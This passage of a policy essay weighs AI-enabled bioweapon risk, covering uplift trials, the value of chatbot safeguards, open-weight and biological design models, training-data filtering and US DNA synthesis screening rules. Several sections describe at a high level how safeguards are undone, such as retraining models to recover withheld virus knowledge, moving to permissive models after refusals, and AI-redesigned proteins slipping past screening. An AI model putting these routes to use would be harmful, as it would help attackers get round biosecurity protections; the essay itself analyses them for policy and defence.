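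The second argument for taking the risk more seriously is that trials take so long that their results describe models attackers have already stopped using. In an essay published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, one of the trial's senior authors reports that it needed four people's full attention for over a year, and that developers released four new leading models while the participants were still in the laboratory. He proposes running such trials about twice a year. This one cost $1.9 million, so two a year would cost $3.8 million, which OpenAI took in about every 100 minutes at its 2025 rate of revenue. He considers a shortage of suitable staff a bigger obstacle than money.

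The third argument is that an average can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose a novice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic without a chatbot, and a chatbot raises that chance by 42%. If 1,000 people tried over a decade, the expected number of pandemics would rise from 0.1 to 0.142. If a pandemic cost $10 trillion, the expected damage would rise by $420 billion. A trial would need more than a million people in each group to detect the chatbot's effect, even if someone could design a safe and legal one.

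The arithmetic is correct, but this argument would justify almost any precaution if the person using it could choose the numbers. If only one person tried in a decade, the expected loss would be $420 million, or $42 million a year, less than the $100 million annual cost of safeguards in the earlier example. The number of people who would seriously try matters as much as how far a chatbot would help them, and the trials don't measure that number.

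### What each view asks of a regulator

If skill and materials are the main obstacles, then governments should concentrate on suppliers, laboratories and the ability to respond to outbreaks. Strict chatbot filters would then delay a lot of legitimate research and prevent few attacks. A regulator that held this view might still require developers to test their models, so that it could reconsider if the models improved.

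Waiting for proof is dangerous if the trials lag behind the models. The METR essay argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because good classifiers take months to develop and become more accurate with use. Zhang and colleagues go further and would require governments and developers either to show that a model does not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or to add much stronger safeguards. That standard is demanding because so few novices complete the core tasks that even a trial with hundreds of participants might be unable to rule out a meaningful effect.

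If misuse is unlikely, a few months of uncertainty may be tolerable for a chatbot that stays under its developer's control, because the developer can tighten its filters after a bad result. According to the essay, this reasoning fails for a release that nobody can reverse.

The two sides also agree on more than their arguments suggest. RAND (2026) recommends nine measures against biological attacks that use AI, and someone who thinks chatbots provide little help could support most of them. Only three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. The others include checks on buyers of materials, better monitoring for signs of misuse, and faster responses to outbreaks. RAND argues that losing access to information and materials may stop a lone person with few resources, while a well-funded group is more likely to be deterred by higher costs or the risk of getting caught.

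A new laboratory trial with 2026 models could change some minds. Experts had predicted that 12 percent of novices would finish the core tasks without chatbots and 27 percent with them. If newer models produced that 15-point gain, it would be hard to argue that a lack of skill stops novices whatever advice they get. If the models gave nearly everyone a workable plan and still only about 6 percent finished, the problem would clearly be novices' laboratory skills, and people who blamed the chatbots' mistakes in 2025 would have to reconsider.

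Neither result would settle how much chatbots help experts. That would take a separate trial in which trained biologists work on a harmless research problem. No trial could refute the argument about rare successes. Better evidence on that would have to come from records of how many people seek help with weapons and how far they get.

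## Open-weight models, design tools and synthetic DNA

Someone refused by ChatGPT or Claude can try another AI system, and many of the alternatives fall outside the rules for large chatbots. How much those rules reduce misuse depends partly on how good the alternatives are and on what an attacker needs besides information. Many of the projects that worry biologists most require made-to-order DNA, and checks on DNA orders work the same way whichever AI model the customer used.

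### Open-weight models

Developers cannot filter an open-weight model after release. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in 2026. If the same gap applied to biology, a law requiring OpenAI and Anthropic to filter a new ability would keep that ability from a determined attacker for about four months.

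The estimate describes general ability, so the gap in biology could be longer or shorter. An open-weight model that does nearly as well on tests may also be worse at guiding a confused beginner. Governments and suppliers can use even a gap of a few months to strengthen other defences.

In August 2025, OpenAI published one of the more careful biological tests of an open-weight model, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Before releasing gpt-oss, the company trained a copy of it to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology, because a hostile user might do the same. The copy was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below "High". It was at most slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk.

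This argument is reasonable for a single release but weaker when every developer uses it. If each new open-weight model were 5 percent more useful to an attacker than the best one before it, the best model would be about twice as useful after 15 releases, even though every developer could truthfully say that its own release changed very little.

The EU's AI Act excuses open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk, so Article 55 still applies to the most powerful ones. The Code also tells signatories to consider how they will release a model and how easily users could remove its protections. California, New York and Illinois make no exception for open-weight models.

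Many open-weight models have fallen below the computing thresholds. A common estimate of training computation multiplies the number of parameters a model uses for each token (a short piece of text) by the number of tokens in its training, and then by six. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, this is 37 billion × 14.8 trillion × 6, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is a third of the EU's threshold and about 3 percent of the American states'. Newer models have probably used more, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

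Enforcement is also harder for open-weight models. If the European Commission ordered a company to withdraw one, everyone who had already downloaded it would keep their copy. Someone who retrains the model usually doesn't take on the developer's duties, because the Commission's guidelines generally apply them only to those who use more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

A government could ban the publication of models above a certain level of biological ability, but this would not stop developers abroad. It would also hurt the researchers who are served worst by vetted access and companies that don't want an AI developer to store their unpublished work. A more modest rule would require every developer to do what OpenAI did and test a deliberately retrained copy of a powerful model before publishing it. The standard for passing should be stricter than for a closed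 model, because the developer cannot correct a mistake after publication.

### Biological design tools

The rules apply even less to biological design tools. Chan and colleagues describe a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 percent were fully open-source. It found no sign that developers restricted access more when a tool was easier to misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites another survey, in which only 3 percent of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

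Computing thresholds miss most of these tools because a fairly small model can be very capable if it learns from detailed biological data, as Hindustan Times explains. Evo 2 is large for a biological model, with 40 billion parameters in its largest version and about nine trillion letters of DNA in its training data. The same estimate gives about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fifth of the EU's threshold and 2 percent of the states'. That is also more than 20 times the threshold for biological models in President Biden's 2023 order. The order might have required Evo 2's developers to report their tests if President Trump had not revoked it.

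A lower threshold alone would not bring these tools under the current laws. The state laws cover models designed for a wide range of tasks, and the European guidelines' criteria include the ability to produce language, images or video. A program that produces only DNA sequences may not qualify, however large it is. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues for a broader reading, and the AI Act lets the Commission designate some models below the threshold.

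Developers also cannot simply copy the safeguards they use on chatbots. A chatbot can refuse a request because of the user's stated purpose, but a design tool may receive only a sequence and a list of desired properties. Chan and colleagues conclude that methods for training chatbots to behave safely transfer poorly to biological models.

The present danger from design tools is easy to exaggerate. In August 2026, scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, but the viruses infect only bacteria. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has used AI to design a new human pathogen and then confirmed in a laboratory that it works. A working sequence is also much easier to produce than an organism that spreads between people and makes them ill.

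Design tools are likely to matter more to skilled groups than to novices, who would struggle to use the output. Rules for these tools should probably depend on what a model can do or what data it was trained on, since a very low computing threshold would burden many harmless research projects. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes that Britain adopt defensive measures for design tools and set up a regulator for the most advanced AI.

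### Withholding dangerous data

Leaving sensitive material out of the training data is one of the few safeguards that might still work after a model's weights are published, because a user cannot recover what the model never learned just by removing its refusals.

The best evidence for data filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data of a fairly small language model. Filtering greatly reduced the model's knowledge of the subject without noticeably harming its other abilities. When the researchers tried to restore that knowledge with further training on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words), they had far less success than with models protected only after training. But the model could still use dangerous information included in a question, so filtering protects less well when a model can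 search the internet.

The evidence from Evo 2 is less encouraging, because further training on 110 human viruses restored part of the ability that its developers had tried to withhold. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of models and the recovery was far from complete. Filtering seems to make misuse harder without preventing it. Filtering may be enough to stop a lone novice, but a group with scientists and its own data could probably undo much of its effect.

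Filtering out data on human viruses also makes a model less useful to scientists who develop vaccines against them. Developers could publish only the filtered model and give those scientists access to a complete one after vetting them. No law on safety plans specifically requires this, but a regulator could ask a developer to explain why it had not done so.

### How substitutes reduce the benefit

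The following calculation is only an illustration. It uses the laboratory trial's estimate that chatbots make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a single typical task in a harmless project. That estimate does not measure attacks. The other numbers are invented.

At that rate, 40 of every 140 successes with a chatbot depend on its help, so removing all of that help would cut successes by 29 percent. If safeguards work only 60 percent of the time, and half of the people refused find an equally good substitute, only 30 percent of users lose the help. That would prevent 12 of the 140 successes, a cut of about 9 percent.

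In general, if chatbots multiply success by *m*, safeguards work a share *b* of the time, and a share *r* of those refused find a substitute, the cut is

*b* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − 1/*m*).

The table applies this to the trial's central estimate and to both ends of its confidence interval.

| Chatbots multiply success by | Cut if all help disappears | Cut with imperfect safeguards and substitutes |
|---|---|---|
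| 0.74 | Nothing to gain | Nothing to gain |
| 1.4 | 29% | 9% |
| 2.62 | 62% | 19% |

A value of 0.74 would mean that chatbots make people less likely to succeed, so taking them away would help an attacker. The trial cannot rule this out for 2025 models, but it is less plausible now that models are better.

Raising the safeguards' success rate from 60 to 90 percent would increase the cut from 9 to about 13 percent. Halving the share of people who find a substitute, from 50 to 25 percent, would have the same effect. So would making the substitutes worse, so that they multiplied success by 1.2 instead of 1.4. A regulator that concentrates on the largest chatbots can only improve the safeguards, and stricter filters usually block more legitimate questions.

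The share of people who find a substitute is probably the hardest number to estimate. The operator Anthropic banned soon arranged for more permissive models, so organised users can do it. An impulsive person might give up after a refusal, or might not know that other models exist. Safeguards therefore probably work best against people who were less likely to succeed anyway.

Safeguards that reduce expected harm only slightly can still be worth a lot, but some may not be worth their cost. In the earlier pandemic example, the expected harm without safeguards was $1 billion a year, so safeguards that halved it were worth $500 million. If they reduced it by only 9 percent, they would be worth about $90 million, slightly less than their $100 million cost.

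### Checking DNA orders

Laboratories often order DNA by sending the sequence they want to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. Synthesis screening adds two checks before shipment. Software compares the order with sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and staff verify that the customer is legitimate.

The supplier's checks apply equally to customers who used Claude, an open-weight model, a design tool or a library. The supplier also has a delivery address and a payment record, which usually identify a customer better than an anonymous conversation does.

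Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all serious attempts need ordered DNA and that screening stops 40 percent of those. Screening would then prevent 20 percent of successful attacks, more than twice as many as the chatbot safeguards in the central case. Together, the two would prevent about 27 percent if they worked independently.

Screening has a serious limit because it cannot stop attacks that need no synthetic DNA. OpenAI said most of the worrying queries reported by The Wall Street Journal concerned poisons, many of which an attacker can obtain without ordering DNA.

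Suppliers of synthetic DNA began screening orders long before chatbots. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists showed that they could build a virus chemically. By the middle of that decade, private organisations had developed screening software for voluntary use. In April 2024 the White House made federal funding for life sciences research conditional on using suppliers that screen, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework in May 2025.

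Screening software has traditionally looked for DNA orders that resemble known dangerous sequences, but AI can design sequences that do the same thing and look quite different. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in which some redesigned proteins escaped detection in computer tests. The researchers did not establish that the designs would be dangerous, and the screening companies distributed fixes before the study was published. The companies' quick response is encouraging, but someone has to keep paying for new fixes.

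Testing what a sequence does would be better than testing what it looks like, but it is difficult to write into a rule. Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that an American standard based on function was due to apply from 13 October 2026, but that the government had not yet issued the guidance that suppliers needed to comply.

### The policy of 5 November 2026

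The White House issued its replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November 2026. It requires researchers with federal life sciences funding to use only approved suppliers when they buy synthetic DNA, RNA or benchtop synthesisers (laboratory machines that make genetic material). The government will phase in the policy over 340 days, according to a Chinese account of an article in the journal Science (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). It should therefore apply fully from October 2027.

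NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what a supplier must do to be approved. The supplier must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of a genetic sequence, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Those records might help victims of an attack trace the material to its source, which is one of the hardest parts of a lawsuit.

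NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test suppliers and software by trying to get past their screening. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance. Verified software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. New benchtop machines will have to block any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

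The penalties are much heavier than those in the state AI laws. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can be treated as the whole institution's. A university that receives $200 million a year from the government could lose up to $1 billion over five years, while California's maximum fine for an AI developer is $1 million per violation. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy.

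### Objections to the policy

The experts who commented on the policy mostly welcomed it and wanted it to go further. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT genetic engineer who gave The New York Times his chatbot transcripts, said it would make DNA harder to misuse, but criticised the 50-letter minimum because it leaves shorter pieces unchecked. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written on behalf of the biosecurity non-profit Sentinel Bio, raises a similar concern. It says recent technical advances have made checks on gene-length orders insufficient by themselves, and AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate without further fixes. Sentinel Bio is supporting ways to screen shorter sequences.

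With a lower minimum, the software would also raise more false alarms for staff to examine, because very short sequences appear in both harmless and dangerous organisms. Esvelt already expects the policy to create a great deal of work for institutions' biosafety officers.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch. The policy also covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones, so many will stay in use without the new controls. Joshua and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop machines. Gronvall thinks screening is necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would also help against natural pandemics.

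NTI's main objection is that the policy covers only people and organisations that take federal research money. In 2024 the biosecurity expert Inglesby said, according to a transcript on Podchaser, that federally funded organisations made up about three quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. Unless suppliers decide to screen everyone, that share probably overstates the policy's protection, because an attacker could choose a supplier that serves only private buyers.

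Suppliers that serve both groups may well do so, since running two systems is awkward. A supplier with only private customers has less reason to. Gronvall explained to KBIA some years ago that the price of making genes keeps falling but the cost of screening does not, because a well-paid employee has to investigate each suspicious order. Suppose screening costs an average of $5 an order. That adds 1 percent to a $500 order but 10 percent to a $50 one, so as DNA gets cheaper, a company that skips screening can more easily undercut competitors that screen.

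The policy also might not last. A future president can rewrite it, and Biden's reporting rules for AI developers ended after a change of administration. NIST's duties also depend on funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford noted that the agency has a lot to do in a short time without assured money. Before the policy appeared, ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) argued that Congress should put the funding condition into law, because sudden changes between administrations could weaken companies' incentive to invest in screening.

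Foreign suppliers are a further gap. An older report, IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, put the American share of the global synthetic biology market at about 40 percent. Border checks are a weak second defence, because American agents lack standard procedures for identifying suspicious biological material, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, arguing that if foreign companies must screen to sell to Americans, many may adopt screening generally. Britain, the EU and New Zealand are also working on their own rules.

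### Bills to cover everyone

Two bipartisan bills in Congress would extend screening beyond federally funded research. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), with Senator Amy Klobuchar on 29 January 2026. The House bill is H.R. 10197. The Senate bill would direct the secretary of commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Every supplier selling to American customers would have to comply and would face audits and attempts to defeat its screening, as AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* explains. The separate Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act would have NIST develop technical standards.

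Neither of the broader bills had become law when NTI wrote about them on 12 November. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. It recommends binding rules within a year of enactment and a review every two years. It also recommends covering resellers, makers of benchtop machines and sales to foreign customers.

Unusually for safety legislation, the bills have the support of both parties and of major American DNA companies, which already pay for screening and want their competitors to do the same. Hopkins nevertheless warns of gridlock in Congress and of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules. For example, large suppliers might favour standards that small rivals could not afford to meet.

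A universal rule would still miss some dangerous orders. Joshua and colleagues propose that by 2030 more than 80 percent of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and that 90 percent should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to keep attackers from knowing which suppliers might let an order through. Because of that uncertainty, even incomplete screening could deter some people from ordering at all, as well as blocking some orders.

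### The June 2026 letter

In June 2026, AI leaders signed an open letter asking Congress to require suppliers to screen DNA and RNA orders and keep records of them. They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, one of the letter's organisers. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) also lists life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials among the signatories. Screening was still largely voluntary at the time (Williams, *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make*, 2026).

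The request was sound, because if AI makes dangerous knowledge easier to get, physical obstacles become more important, especially for stopping people who use open-weight models.

It was also a request for a rule whose cost would fall on other companies. DNA suppliers would pay for the software and staff, and laboratories would face higher prices and slower deliveries. AI developers would pay almost nothing and would be less likely to be blamed for an attack. If universal screening halved the risk in the pandemic example, the developer's expected liability would fall from $10 million to $5 million a year without any effort of its own. Society would save $500 million, so the measure would still be worthwhile if it cost less than that.

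The companies' self-interest is therefore a poor reason to reject the proposal, especially since leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed the same letter. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported regulation of themselves by backing the Illinois law that requires audits of their safety plans. A developer would deserve more suspicion if it used DNA screening to argue that its chatbot needed no safeguards.

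Screening weakens the case for strict chatbot filters somewhat, because it would stop some of the attacks that the filters now prevent. If it halved the risk in the example, the filters' benefit to society would fall from $500 million to $250 million a year, still well above their $100 million cost. Screening would have to stop more than 80 percent of attacks before the filters were no longer worthwhile, and no system that exempts private buyers or older machines is likely to stop nearly that many.

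Congress could also ask AI developers to share the cost. Their models are one reason screening software needs constant repair, and NIST lacks assured funding to test it. A fee on the largest developers could pay for that work without raising the price of DNA for small laboratories.
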